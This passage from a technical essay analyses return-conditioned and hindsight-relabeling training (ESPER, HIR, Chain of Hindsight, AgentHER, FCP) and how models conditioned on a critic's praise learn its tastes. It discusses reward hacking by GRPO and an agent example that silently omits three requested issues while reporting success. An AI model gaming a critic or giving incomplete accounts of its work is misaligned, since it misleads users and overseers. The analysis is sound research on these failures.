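Paster and colleagues' remedy, called ESPER, replaces each attempt's return with the average return of attempts that behaved the same way. In the gambling task, every small gamble then has the label −2.5, including the lucky ones, and only the safe action has 1. Schmidhuber had already suggested training on expected rewards in environments with chance events.

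Longer tasks are harder because no two attempts are quite alike, which makes it difficult to tell which ones behaved in the same way. ESPER trains a network to sort attempts into clusters that should help to predict the agent's actions but not what the environment does next. A cluster of "attempts that won the bet" would break the second rule, since it would reveal the result of the bet. ESPER then calculates the average return of each cluster and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these averages.

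Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the data comes from a player who plays only in that column and so wins when the opponent fails to block it. The other game is a short version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The player gets a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile. The highest possible average return is 1 in all three tasks.

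| Task | Return-conditioned policy | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The 0.80 for Connect Four is probably a mistake. According to the paper's text, this policy can average at most 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games, and a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to 100% of the 5 million recorded steps did not improve the return-conditioned policy, as we would expect from the gambling calculation.

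They also prove that, with unlimited data, a policy conditioned on an outcome reliably achieves it if and only if knowing that outcome wouldn't change the odds of any chance event along the way. A return of 1 doesn't meet this condition in the gambling task, because the small gamble always paid off in the attempts that returned 1.

ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment, and its clustering is sensitive to training settings. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) developed a related method that conditions only on what the agent can control. This method also outperformed ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments.

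### When a high target gives the best policy

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out conditions under which asking for a return is enough to get it. The requested return must occur in the data, with probability at least α from every starting state. The environment must be nearly deterministic, so that each step departs from its usual result with probability at most ε. And the target must go down by the reward received at each step, as it does in Decision Transformer. For a task of H steps, the policy's average return then falls short of the target by at most

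ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

If nothing is random, ε is zero and the policy achieves the return the user asked for. To get the best possible policy, the user also has to know the best achievable return and ask for exactly that. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio, 2025) similarly proved that such methods come close to optimal behaviour if the environment is close enough to deterministic.

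The 1/α in the bound means that asking for a rare return is risky. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a safe action always returns a little less than 1, say 0.9, and a gamble returns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A user who asks for 1 gets a policy that always gambles and averages 0.1. New rounds of data don't help, because the safe action never returns 1. A user who asks for 0.9 gets the safe action every time.

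The method can also fail for lack of data, even when nothing is random. In another of their examples, a policy makes the right first move only if the user asks for a return so high that it occurs in at most one of 10^(H/2) attempts, where H is the number of steps. For a 20-step task, that is one in ten billion. Methods that estimate the value of each action don't have this problem, because they can join a good beginning from one attempt to a good ending from another. Researchers call this stitching. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' tests, those methods did better on most datasets, and by a wide margin on mazes that required stitching.

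Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* that ordinary return conditioning can't do better than the best attempt in its data, because the target at every step has to match a recorded attempt. They instead ask, at each state, for the best return any recorded attempt achieved from there on, which allows stitching.

That doesn't carry over easily to text. The state of a half-written answer is everything written so far, so once two answers differ by a single word, they never share a state again. A model trained on correct but slow code and fast but buggy code can't join pieces of them through a common state.

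Russo gives an example in which raising the target first helps and then hurts. There are 100 slot machine arms, each paying between 0 and 1, and the starting policy picks them equally often. One arm averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payments tend to be near 0 or near 1. A choice counts as successful if it pays more than the target, and the new policy imitates the successful choices.

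With a threshold of 0.8, the special arm succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical ordinary arm about 30%, so conditioning roughly triples the special arm's share. With a threshold of 0.99, the special arm succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical ordinary arm 6.4%, because the ordinary arm's reward is more often close to 1. Conditioning then favours the volatile arms, and the average reward falls. The change happens at a threshold of about 0.97.

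Asking for a critic's rarest praise could have the same effect. Suppose a critic calls most good proofs "correct and clear" and only occasionally writes "the best proof I have read". Proofs in an unusual style that sometimes delights this critic and sometimes annoys them may earn the second comment more often than reliably good proofs do. Asking for that comment would then lead the model to write in the unusual style, even if the critic likes it less on average.

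### Targets above anything in the data

When a user asks for a return higher than any in the data, the network has no examples to reproduce, so the result depends on how it generalises. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Zheng and Grover, 2022) compares Decision Transformer with RvS, a simpler network that receives the state and the target return together as one input. On a simulated walking task, when most of the recorded attempts were poor, RvS's performance dropped sharply once the target passed a point near the best return in the data. RvS stayed stable with better data, and Decision Transformer stayed stable on all three datasets shown for this task.

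Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was ignoring extreme targets, which it can do because it receives the return as a separate token. They built a version that merges the return and the state into one token, so that the network couldn't ignore the return. This version's performance fell quickly when the target went beyond the data, as RvS's had. The original model's stability therefore doesn't mean that it was responding to the request for an exceptional score.

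Their own method gives high-scoring attempts more weight in training. For RvS, it also takes some of the best attempts, raises their recorded returns above the maximum in the data, and trains the network to produce nearly the same actions. The network thus learns to stay close to the best attempts when asked for a return above that maximum. On average, the method improved RvS by 18% and Decision Transformer by 8%.

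High targets can help. Chen and colleagues found that Decision Transformer could sometimes extrapolate beyond its data, for example on the Atari game Seaquest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DWM, a model that predicts future states given a target return. In the paper's experiments, targets above the maximum in the data generally worked better than targets within the data's range.

The equivalent for a language model is praise more glowing than any critique in its training. If the warmest critique was "correct and clearly argued", a user might ask for "the most brilliant proof ever written". The model could treat this as ordinary praise, write something worse, or write something better. Unlike a network given an unfamiliar number, it has at least seen superlatives in ordinary text, but these often come from advertisements and fan mail, which are poor guides to writing proofs. If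 stronger praise doesn't change the output, the model may be ignoring the extra words, as Decision Transformer seems to have done with large numbers.

Developers could borrow Nguyen and colleagues' remedy by pairing some of the best answers in their training data with stronger praise than the critic gave. This would teach the model to respond to extravagant praise with answers like those, although the critic's ratings would still determine which answers count as best.

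### Lucky praise and consistent tastes

The problem in the gambling task shouldn't arise when a model writes a single answer. Adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text, and Russo uses language generation as his example of a deterministic environment. A model that imitates the praised answers therefore doesn't need luck to get the same result. In a deterministic environment, ESPER also becomes ordinary return conditioning, because each attempt gets its own cluster. But Paster and colleagues list conversations among tasks that involve chance, since the model doesn't control what the other person will say.

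The critic's verdict can also depend on chance when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose the model can answer some kind of question no better than by flipping a coin. If it admits this, the critic always writes "honest but incomplete". If it guesses confidently, the critic writes "excellent" when the guess is right and "wrong" when it isn't. Even though the critic made no mistakes, conditioning on "excellent" produces only confident guesses, because admissions never receive that verdict. Averaging the verdicts over many such questions, as ESPER does with returns, would show that guessing receives "wrong" as often as "excellent".

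Critics do make mistakes, however, and it matters whether the mistakes are random. Take the reference policy from the earlier proof example, which succeeds 40% of the time and polishes a quarter of its wrong proofs. Imagine two critics who both praise every correct proof and a quarter of the wrong ones. One is lenient at random, so each wrong proof has a 25% chance of praise at every reading. The other has a taste for polish and praises every polished wrong proof but no plain wrong ones. If the model learns perfectly, its success rates are:

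| Method | Randomly lenient critic | Critic with a taste for polish |
|---|---|---|
| One round of conditioning | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Two rounds | 91.4% | 72.7% |
| Three rounds | 97.7% | 72.7% |
| One round, asking for praise at all of five separate readings | 99.9% | 72.7% |

After one round, the two critics give the same success rate. The first critic's random leniency acts like luck in the gambling task, since a wrong proof that gets praise once will probably not get it again. Extra rounds or extra readings therefore remove most of the wrong proofs. The second critic praises a polished wrong proof every time, just as it praises a correct one. Both get equally good verdicts on average, so ESPER's remedy of averaging cannot separate them.

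Extra readings help with random mistakes only if the mistakes are independent. A tired reviewer who reads the same proof five times in one afternoon may be too generous each time. A language model that judges the same proof five times may give different verdicts, but all five reflect the same tastes.

Averaging a critic's judgments can even make its taste more harmful. The original critic in the proof example praised wrong polished proofs 95% of the time and correct polished ones 90%, and one round of conditioning still raised success to 59%. Suppose the developers instead have this critic read every proof many times and label it with the average praise rate. If they then ask for the highest rate, 95%, the model writes only polished wrong proofs, for a success rate of zero, whereas every proof is correct if they ask for 90%. Here too, the developers would need gold labels to know which rate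 to ask for.

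## Hindsight relabeling and who writes the label

A simulator calculates the return of every attempt in a decision transformer's training data, so the returns are accurate even when an attempt succeeded by luck. Hindsight relabeling replaces the return with a description. Developers let a model attempt a task, describe what the attempt achieved, and train the model on it as an example of how to achieve that. Conditioning on praise is a version of this in which the description is a critique. What the model learns then depends on whether the description is true and who wrote it.

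### A puck that stops in the wrong place

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique for robots. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm has to hit a puck with the right force to slide it along a slippery table to a target beyond the arm's reach. The robot gets a reward of −1 at every step until the puck is at the target. Early in training, the puck almost never reaches the target, so nearly all attempts earn the same reward and the robot has little to learn from.

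Their method stores each attempt twice, once with the original goal and once with the place where the puck stopped as the goal. If the target was 80 cm away and the puck stopped at 60 cm, the second copy is a perfect example of how to slide a puck 60 cm. A network that receives the goal as an input can learn from many such examples how force relates to distance, and use this to reach 80 cm.

To write this as a formula, let f_g(s) be 1 if the state s meets the goal g, and 0 otherwise. The method needs a rule m that finds, for any state, a goal which that state meets:

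f_m(s)(s) = 1 for every state s

For the puck, m(s) is its position, so the label is true by construction and nobody has to judge whether the shot was good. Changing the goal afterwards is legitimate because the goal influenced how the robot moved but not how the puck slid.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried a puzzle in which an agent flips one bit at a time to turn one random row of bits into another. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that explores at random will practically never reach the target. A standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle only for rows of up to 13 bits, but with relabeling it solved rows of up to 50.

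### Facts, descriptions and verdicts

A puck's position can be measured, and an answer can be compared with an answer key. Longer tasks may have no simple measurement, so a language model might instead write a description of what an attempt did, such as "finds the cheapest of seven suppliers". This description can be wrong, but someone can check it against the record of the attempt. A label such as "a helpful answer" is the critic's judgment, so it is only as accurate as the critic.

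A critic's verdict is also true by construction in one sense, because an answer the critic called helpful did win the critic's approval, just as the puck did reach 60 cm. The training data therefore contains accurate examples of how to get the critic to write "helpful", but these are accurate examples of how to be helpful only if the critic judges helpfulness well.

Suppose the robot's camera always reads the puck as 10 cm further away than it is. The robot will learn to stop the puck 10 cm short of every target, and developers who test it with the same camera will see it hit the target every time. A critic with consistent tastes has the same effect when it both labels the training data and judges the result.

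### Labels from an answer key

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, applied relabeling to language models. Their method, hindsight instruction relabeling (HIR), starts with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". The model answers, and a program compares its answer with the known correct answer. If the model's answer is wrong, the program changes the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem". The model then trains on the instruction, the question and its answer.

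One of their questions is about three golfers. Eve finished above Amy, Eli finished below Amy, and the model has to choose who came last. If it chooses Amy, the training example becomes a request for a wrong answer, followed by "Amy". The label "wrong" can be checked against a gold answer key.

They tested the method on 12 reasoning tasks with FLAN-T5-large, a small language model. The average scores on test questions were:

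| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 26.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers | 34.7% |
| Imitating only the model's correct answers | 56.2% |
| Supervised training on the known answers | 64.1% |
| HIR | 67.7% |

The reinforcement learning baseline is weak. It did no better than the untrained model on several tasks, and Zhang and colleagues found its performance unsatisfactory after much tuning. Imitating only the correct answers is a fairer comparison, and HIR's 11.5-point lead over it suggests that the wrong answers were useful. However, more than half of this lead comes from two tasks, both of which involve tracking balls that people swap. HIR was also sensitive to its settings. On one logic task, removing label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, cut accuracy from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%.

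An error in the answer key would label a wrong answer "correct" and train the model to give that answer when a user asks for a correct one. A few scattered errors might do little harm, because they have no pattern that carries over to new questions. But a key that was consistently wrong about one kind of question would teach the model to get that kind wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest labels based on a reward model's scores, such as an instruction to write an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data. This label would be a verdict, and asking for a high rank would be a praise condition. They didn't test these labels because they had no human feedback to train the reward model on.

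### Labels from people's preferences

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, did use verdicts. Their data consists of pairs of answers or summaries, with a record of which one a person preferred. They put both into one training text, each after a word or phrase of feedback. Either answer can come first, as in this example:

`question Bad: worse answer Good: better answer`

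Some versions use fuller phrases, such as "a bad summary is" and "a good summary is". The model learns to predict the answers but not the feedback. The two answers are often similar, so the model could do well by copying the first. To discourage this, training hides up to 5% of the earlier text at random. In use, the prompt contains only the question and "Good", and the model writes the answer.

The researchers hired 75 people to compare the outputs with those of other methods. The results against reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were:

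| Criterion | Preferred Chain of Hindsight | Preferred RLHF | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: accuracy | 38.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Summaries: coherence | 47.9% | 31.6% | 20.5% |
| Summaries: coverage | 49.2% | 28.9% | 21.9% |
| Dialogue: helpfulness | 33.4% | 25.8% | 40.8% |
| Dialogue: harmlessness | 40.3% | 20.9% | 38.8% |

Raters also favored Chain of Hindsight over supervised training on the preferred outputs, by 44.0% to 28.2% on summaries. Another baseline, closer to conditioning on praise, gave the model a single output preceded by its feedback. Raters favored Chain of Hindsight over this too, by 42.3% to 29.6%, so showing the model a comparison seems to help.

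These results show that the method earns approval, but they are weaker evidence of task success because human preferences both supplied the labels and measured the result. For summaries, the raters followed instructions based on those from the earlier study that collected the training preferences. If both groups of raters overrated fluent summaries, the test couldn't reveal it.

The model's lead over RLHF was smallest on accuracy, the criterion that depends least on taste. That might mean the model learned style more than substance, but its lead over supervised training was slightly larger for accuracy than for coherence, so the pattern isn't consistent.

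A mistaken preference could do particular damage in this format. If a rater prefers a smooth summary with an invented detail to a clumsy but accurate one, the training text puts the accurate summary after "Bad" and the smooth one after "Good", and the invented detail is one of the main differences between them. The paper's list of feedback phrases contains three in which the better answer follows the unfavourable phrase. This is probably a misprint, but if the researchers did train on these phrases, those examples taught the model to write the worse answer when asked for a good one.

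### Failures the critic spots and failures it praises

Both methods keep bad outputs as training data, which their creators consider an advantage over imitating only successes. But training an ideal conditional model on correctly labeled bad outputs doesn't change what it writes when asked for a good one.

Suppose a critic labels 100 answers to a question and praises all 40 that are correct. If it also spots all 60 wrong answers, the ideal model writes only correct answers when asked for a good one, as if the developers had thrown the wrong ones away. Any wrong answers the critic praises become examples of good answers. If it praises 10, the model's success rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%. If it praises 30, the rate is 40 out of 70, or 57%.

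Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about robots in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*. If nobody will ever ask a policy to fail, labelling an attempt as a failure amounts to discarding it. In a simple simulation, they found that discarding mediocre attempts this way hurt when data was scarce and helped when it was plentiful.

Real models can still benefit from the failures a critic spots, because the same network is trained on every label. To predict which answers follow "wrong", it has to represent something about what makes them wrong, and this may help it produce correct ones. HIR encourages this with an extra training term that makes an answer less likely under instructions it doesn't match. The benefit disappears if the critic can't tell good answers from bad, since the network then learns to represent whatever the critic responds to.

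A missed shot also teaches a more useful skill than a wrong answer does. Someone may well want to slide a puck 60 cm, but hardly anyone wants a wrong answer to a question about golfers. To get the full benefit of relabeling, developers need to find a task that the failed attempt did accomplish.

### Labels that a model writes

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, does this for agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks by opening web pages and using software tools. An agent that compares seven suppliers may fail because none is below the price limit, but its record is a good example of how to compare suppliers. AgentHER finds a request that fits what the agent did:

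1. A model classifies the failure and discards hopeless attempts, such as those with invented observations.
2. A model lists what the attempt achieved, using only evidence from its record.
3. A relabeler, GPT-4o-mini, writes a new request that the attempt would satisfy. A verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, which a different company trained, checks the request against the record.
4. A program turns each accepted request and its attempt into training data.

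The relabeler gets up to three tries. Normally both models must be confident enough, but a fallback lets in some requests that only the relabeler accepted. The label is therefore one model's description, which a second model has usually checked for accuracy. It names a task and contains no praise, so the user of the trained model writes an ordinary request.

Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful attempts on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on shopping, coding and other websites, and tested the trained models on 200 different tasks. Across four models, AgentHER raised the success rate by 7.6 to 8.7 percentage points compared with training on successes alone. On ToolBench, a benchmark of tasks with software tools, the gains were 7.6 to 11.4 points. Three annotators also checked samples of the labels. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the WebArena results were:

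| Training data | Invalid labels | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Relabeled, two different models check | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| Relabeled, the same model checks twice | 4.4% | 26.0% |
| Relabeled, one model checks | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| Relabeled, no confidence threshold | 15.0% | 22.3% |
| Random requests attached to failures | Not measured | 20.4% |
| Successes only | None added | 17.8% |

More accurate labels went with better agents. But the second model's advantage rests on very few errors, with 4 invalid labels among 137, compared with 10 among 169 with one model. Even random requests beat training on successes alone. Perhaps any coherent attempt teaches an agent something about using websites, and random errors have no pattern for it to learn. Marking the failures as failures helped little, giving a success rate of 14.5%, compared with 13.9% for the same attempts under their original requests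 with no mark.

Ding also estimates how much label error the method can tolerate. If a share p of the labels is valid, a valid example adds Δ to performance and an invalid one subtracts at most ε, then the expected gain is at least

p · Δ − (1 − p) · ε

If 97.1% of labels are valid, training still helps unless an invalid example does more than 33 times as much harm as a valid one does good. This assumes that errors are independent. If the two models share a blind spot, the errors all bias the agent in the same direction.

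One of the paper's examples suggests such a blind spot. A user wanted a list of their open issues on a coding website that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, applied a filter that left the 8 recently updated ones, and reported "8 open issues, all recent". The relabeler turned the request into one for all open issues with their labels and dates, and both models accepted this because the agent had found all 11. Yet its final answer leaves out three issues, which must have been the ones the user originally wanted. An agent that trains on this example learns that it can omit some issues when a user asks for all of them.

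Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, check the label more directly. They also have a model write a new task for a failed attempt, but they then run the agent again on that task to test whether it can do what the model described. About half of these attempts pass. A failure doesn't prove that the model misdescribed the first attempt, since the agent may act differently the second time.

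In BREW, a separate model reads each of the agent's attempts and its pass or fail label, then writes lessons into a text file that the agent can consult. The agent's weights don't change. Kirtania and colleagues note that the same behaviour produces a warning if it is labelled a failure and a recommendation if it is labelled a pass. A false pass would therefore become bad advice. But people can read the file and delete the advice, which is much harder to do with a habit in a model's weights.

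### When imitating successes makes a policy worse

Eysenbach and colleagues show that repeated relabeling can make a policy worse at what the user asks for, even when every label is accurate. This happens because developers pool attempts from different requests before relabeling them.

Suppose a critic praises 80% of detailed answers and 40% of brief ones. When prompted for a praised answer, the model already writes a detailed one 90% of the time, so 76% of its answers to that prompt earn praise. When prompted for a criticised answer, it writes a detailed one only 10% of the time. The developers collect 50 answers with each prompt and label each answer with the critic's verdict.

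Of the 100 pooled answers, 50 are detailed and 50 are brief. The critic praises 40 of the detailed answers and 20 of the brief ones. Two thirds of the praised answers are therefore detailed, so the new model writes a detailed answer only 67% of the time when conditioned on praise. The praise rate falls from 76% to 67%.

This is compatible with Russo's guarantee that conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, because it compares the new policy with the one that produced the data. The pooled answers earned praise 60% of the time, so 67% is an improvement, but it is still worse than the model could do before when asked for praise.

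If users want only one outcome, the developers can collect new data by requesting only that outcome. In the example, 90 of 100 answers are then detailed, and the critic praises 72 of these and 4 of the 10 brief ones. The next model writes detailed answers 95% of the time, and its praise rate rises to 78%. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this process, if repeated exactly, leads to the best policy for the chosen outcome. If that outcome is a favorable verdict, the best policy is the one that earns the most praise.

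HIR already works this way, since it always prompts for correct answers when collecting data. Luo and colleagues' method for conditioning on critiques comes close, because its second stage prompts only with favourable critiques, but it still pools different kinds of praise.

For users who want several outcomes, Eysenbach and colleagues propose a correction. They train one policy on the relabeled data and another on the pooled actions without labels. They divide the first policy's probabilities by the second's to measure how strongly each action is associated with the outcome, then multiply the old policy by this ratio. In the example, this gives the same 95% as collecting data with one request.

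The size of the problem depends on the data. On a standard set of simulated tasks, such as pushing a puck or opening a door, the correction improved results by a median of 3%. When the researchers made the recorded actions mostly poor, the median improvement was 149%, and when they made the goals uneven, it was 62%. Pooling does no harm when different requests lead to different situations. Because the question is part of the model's input, answers to different questions stay separate, but requests for praise and for criticism of an answer to the same question are pooled.

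## Training on critiques and prompting with praise

The labels in hindsight relabeling range from a measured distance to a whole new request, but several language-model methods from 2022 and 2023 used much shorter ones. In conditional pretraining, a program scores each passage of ordinary training text and puts a special token in front of it to mark it as good or bad. Users later begin their prompts with the good token. Quark sorts a model's own outputs into bands by reward, trains the model on each output with a token for its band, and then uses the top band's token to generate the next batch. SteerLM uses several scores instead of one token, so users can set quality, humour and toxicity separately. All three methods condition the model on a simple form of praise, but their labels can't express a remark that nobody planned for, such as "correct, but the last step comes out of nowhere". The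 feedback-conditional policy (FCP) of Luo and colleagues replaces the token with the critic's own words.

### From eight answers to a pool of praise

Luo and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, meaning one that has learned to continue text but has had no further training to follow instructions. For mathematics, their questions come from Big-Math, a collection of 251,000 problems. In the first stage, which they call offline, every answer comes from the base model:

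1. The model writes eight answers to each question.
2. The researchers drop the questions on which all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong. From each of the others they pick one right answer and one wrong one.
3. The critic, GPT-5-nano, writes a critique of each chosen answer and gives it a score from 0 to 10.
4. The model trains on sequences that consist of the critique, the question and the answer, in that order. Two new tokens mark where the critique begins and ends. The model learns to predict the answer, not the critique.
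5. Critiques with good scores go into a pool of praise conditions for later use.

The critic's instructions call for a general summary that doesn't mention where the answer goes wrong. One favourable critique begins "Correct and clear; succinct and logically sound". So a typical critique contains a verdict on the final answer and a few remarks about length, rigour and clarity.

In the second, online stage, a program puts a randomly chosen critique from the pool in front of a question, and the model writes four answers. GPT-5-nano critiques each answer, and the model trains on the answers with these new critiques in place of the one from the pool. If the prompt contains "correct and clear" and two of the four answers are right, those two will probably get similar praise, and training makes answers like them more likely when such praise appears in a prompt. The other two might get "incorrect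 and incomplete", and training makes answers like them more likely after that critique. The prompts in the next batch again contain praise. Each batch has 2,048 questions, so it produces 8,192 new critiques.

### About level with reinforcement learning

The main rival is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average score of other answers to the same question. Luo and colleagues gave it GPT-5-nano's scores as the reward, so both methods learned from the same critic. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of general reasoning:

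| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Imitating correct answers only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| FCP, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| FCP, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

In mathematics, FCP leads GRPO by 0.3 points. It is ahead on three of the five benchmarks and behind on two, and two of the five are AIME contests with only 30 questions each. FCP also fell below GRPO, averaging 35.3%, when each batch had 512 questions instead of 2,048. The methods seem about equal, which is still notable because FCP never uses a score as a reward.

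The offline stage alone gained only 1.8 points in mathematics, less than imitating the correct answers did. As with decision transformers, simply filtering the data was at least as good as conditioning. The gain was also far smaller than the formula for the ideal conditional policy implies. The critic, GPT-5-nano, saw the known final answers, so it should rarely have called a wrong answer correct. With such a critic, the ideal policy would be right on every question that the base model answers correctly even once in a hundred tries. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, the offline stage raised accuracy only from 63.8% to 68.7%.

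The ideal policy already contains the critic's verdict on every possible answer, but a real model has to solve a new problem to work out which answer the critic would call "correct". Matching the critic's remarks on style is much easier, because a model can tell whether an answer is short or has numbered steps without knowing whether it is right. So even when the critiques are honest and accurate, a model trained on them might learn to match the critic's taste in style sooner than it learns to give correct answers.

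### Where the gold labels came in

Luo and colleagues describe FCP as working without verifiers, conversion to scores or data filtering. This is true of the training objective, but their experiments used a correctness check to choose the offline answers, used the critic's scores to build the pool of praise, and filtered out questions that were always or never solved.

Picking one right and one wrong answer makes the critic's praise look more trustworthy than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose that the base model gets one of its eight answers to a question right, and that a critic without the answer key praises 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the developers collected critiques of all eight answers, about 56% of the praised answers would be right. If they first pick one right answer and one wrong one, 90% of the praised answers are right. Developers can make this selection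 only where they already have gold labels, which they don't have for requests such as career advice.

The paper's one stated requirement for critiques is that they be "non-deceptive", by which Luo and colleagues mean that a critique must be the critic's actual reaction to the output. A sincere reviewer who overlooks an error meets this requirement, so it does not rule out mistaken praise.

Alongside its professional review, GPT-5-nano also wrote a comment in the style of an ordinary user, such as "That looks right to me, concise and easy to follow." Training on these comments gave 32.8%, compared with 35.3% for the professional reviews under the same settings. This suggests that vague, chatty language is enough for the method to work. It doesn't show that real users' comments would be enough, because GPT-5-nano wrote each imitation comment in the same response as the professional review,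 with the correct answer in its prompt. Real users who ask for help with a problem usually don't know the answer.

The mathematics benchmarks can't provide much evidence about false praise either. They check final answers, and the critic also had final answers to check against, so whatever it judged "correct" in training would also count as correct on the test. The benchmarks therefore couldn't distinguish between the three policies that a praise condition might produce. If the critic favored proofs that sound rigorous, the model might have learned to write them, but checking only the final answers wouldn't show this.

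### Three ways of being "correct"

A small experiment by Luo and colleagues is the most informative on whether the model learns the critic's tastes. They put different critiques before the MATH500 questions and measured accuracy and the share of answers that contained computer code. For comparison, they used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, and stated in the prompt what critique its answer should receive.

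| Critique in the prompt | FCP accuracy | FCP answers with code | Instruct model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Accurate and clear; concise and coherent reasoning; correct conclusion." | 68.5% | 22.7% | 76.2% |
| "Correct and readable overall", but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 77.5% |
| "Correct and clear, though slightly verbose with superfluous code." | 53.9% | 74.3% | 76.6% |
| "Incoherent and incomplete. Random and unfocused. Unclear and disorganized." | 17.1% | 55.6% | 77.4% |

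Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that FCP has learned to respond to critiques, and it has. The drop to 17.1% also supports their point that a model can train on bad answers without writing them when a user asks for good ones.

But the complaints in the harsh critique are all about form, and an incoherent, disorganized answer can still end with the right number. The model's answers were mostly wrong, and more than twice as long as the praised ones. Rambling answers in the training data were presumably wrong most of the time, and the model learned the two features together. Some of the drop in accuracy may be unavoidable, though, because a language model reasons in the text it writes, and writing incoherently makes its reasoning worse.

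The other three critiques all describe the answer as correct or accurate, yet FCP's accuracy varies by 14.6 points across them, depending on the remarks about style. A policy that followed the task would be about equally accurate in each case and would add padding or needless code as required. With the critique that mentions superfluous code, the model is less accurate than the base model was with no critique, even though that critique starts with "Correct and clear". About three quarters of its answers include code, and just over half are correct.

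The model seems to be following the critic's tastes, or at least treating "correct" as one part of a general impression. Code appears in 22.7% of the answers to the favourable critique and 55.6% of the answers to the harsh one, which suggests that code and poor answers went together in training. A mention of code might then bring out other features of poor answers too. Another explanation is that the model is worse at problems when it uses code, since it can't run the program and has to guess the output. The base model's accuracy on answers in which it happens to write code would help to decide between these explanations. If that is also about 54%, then the word "correct" didn't improve accuracy.

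The instruct model hardly reacts to any of this. Its accuracy stays between 76% and 78%, and it never writes code, even after the critique that mentions code. Its original training data presumably included many reviews, so learning how praise and criticism are used in ordinary text isn't enough to make a model act on a praise condition. FCP's responses to the critiques must come largely from the training pairs, and so from one critic's use of words. The comparison is imperfect because the instruct model's later training taught it to give its best answer regardless of the critique. The base model without FCP training, prompted with the same critiques, would have been a better control.

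### Concise, more concise

The critic's taste for concise answers made training unstable. Many favourable critiques praised concision, and when the pool included them, the model's answers kept getting shorter during the online stage. Luo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop in which short answers receive praise for concision, the model learns to write short answers when prompted with such praise, and the next batch is shorter still. When they removed every critique that mentioned length from the pool, answers grew steadily longer, as they did with GRPO.

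Repeated conditioning should produce this loop. Suppose the critic calls 60% of short answers and 40% of long ones concise. If every round starts with a request for concision and the model fits the data exactly, the ratio of short answers to long ones grows by a factor of 1.5 per round. After ten rounds it has grown about 58-fold, although the critic had only a mild preference. Concision is a virtue in a finished proof, but a model that reasons as it writes needs to write at greater length, and Luo and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning helps it solve problems reliably.

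The developers could fix the problem because length is easy to plot and "concise" is easy to search for. A preference for confident conclusions would be harder to find. The critic might never mention confidence in a critique, but be slightly more likely to call confident answers "rigorous". Deleting "rigorous" from the pool would also remove something the developers want.

By default, the four answers to a question share one praise condition. Drawing a separate condition for each answer lowered accuracy slightly, from 35.3% to 34.1%. Varying the praise might also keep any single taste from growing, but this experiment tested accuracy with an informed critic, so it provides little evidence about that.

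### Lower scores at the same accuracy

Luo and colleagues argue from training curves that FCP avoids reward hacking. Both FCP and GRPO reach their best accuracy within 30 steps, and GPT-5-nano's scores for both rise quickly at first. Later, GRPO's answers get higher scores than FCP's, although the two models are about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this to mean that GRPO has learned to raise its scores without becoming more accurate, and that FCP hasn't.

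GRPO's extra points could come from flattering the critic or from clearer explanations, and the accuracy of final answers doesn't show which. The score covers rigour, completeness and clarity as well as the final answer. A fair teacher would likewise give the higher mark to whichever of two students explained the working better, even if both got the same number of sums right. GRPO also raised accuracy in mathematics by more than 11 points, so it did no visible damage.

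FCP's lower scores could also mean that it optimises more slowly. In that case it would do less harm in the first 30 steps, but the harm could still come later, because each further round of conditioning strengthens the selection. Scores are also a poor measure of over-optimisation in FCP, which conditions on favourable critiques rather than maximising scores. A better measure would be how often wrong answers receive favourable critiques as training goes on. With this critic, that rate would probably stay low for both methods, because GPT-5-nano has an answer key and is hard to mislead, so the experiment gave little opportunity for reward hacking on correctness. On length, where the critic relied on its own preferences, FCP did optimise for praise until training became unstable.

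### Critiques of a failed attempt

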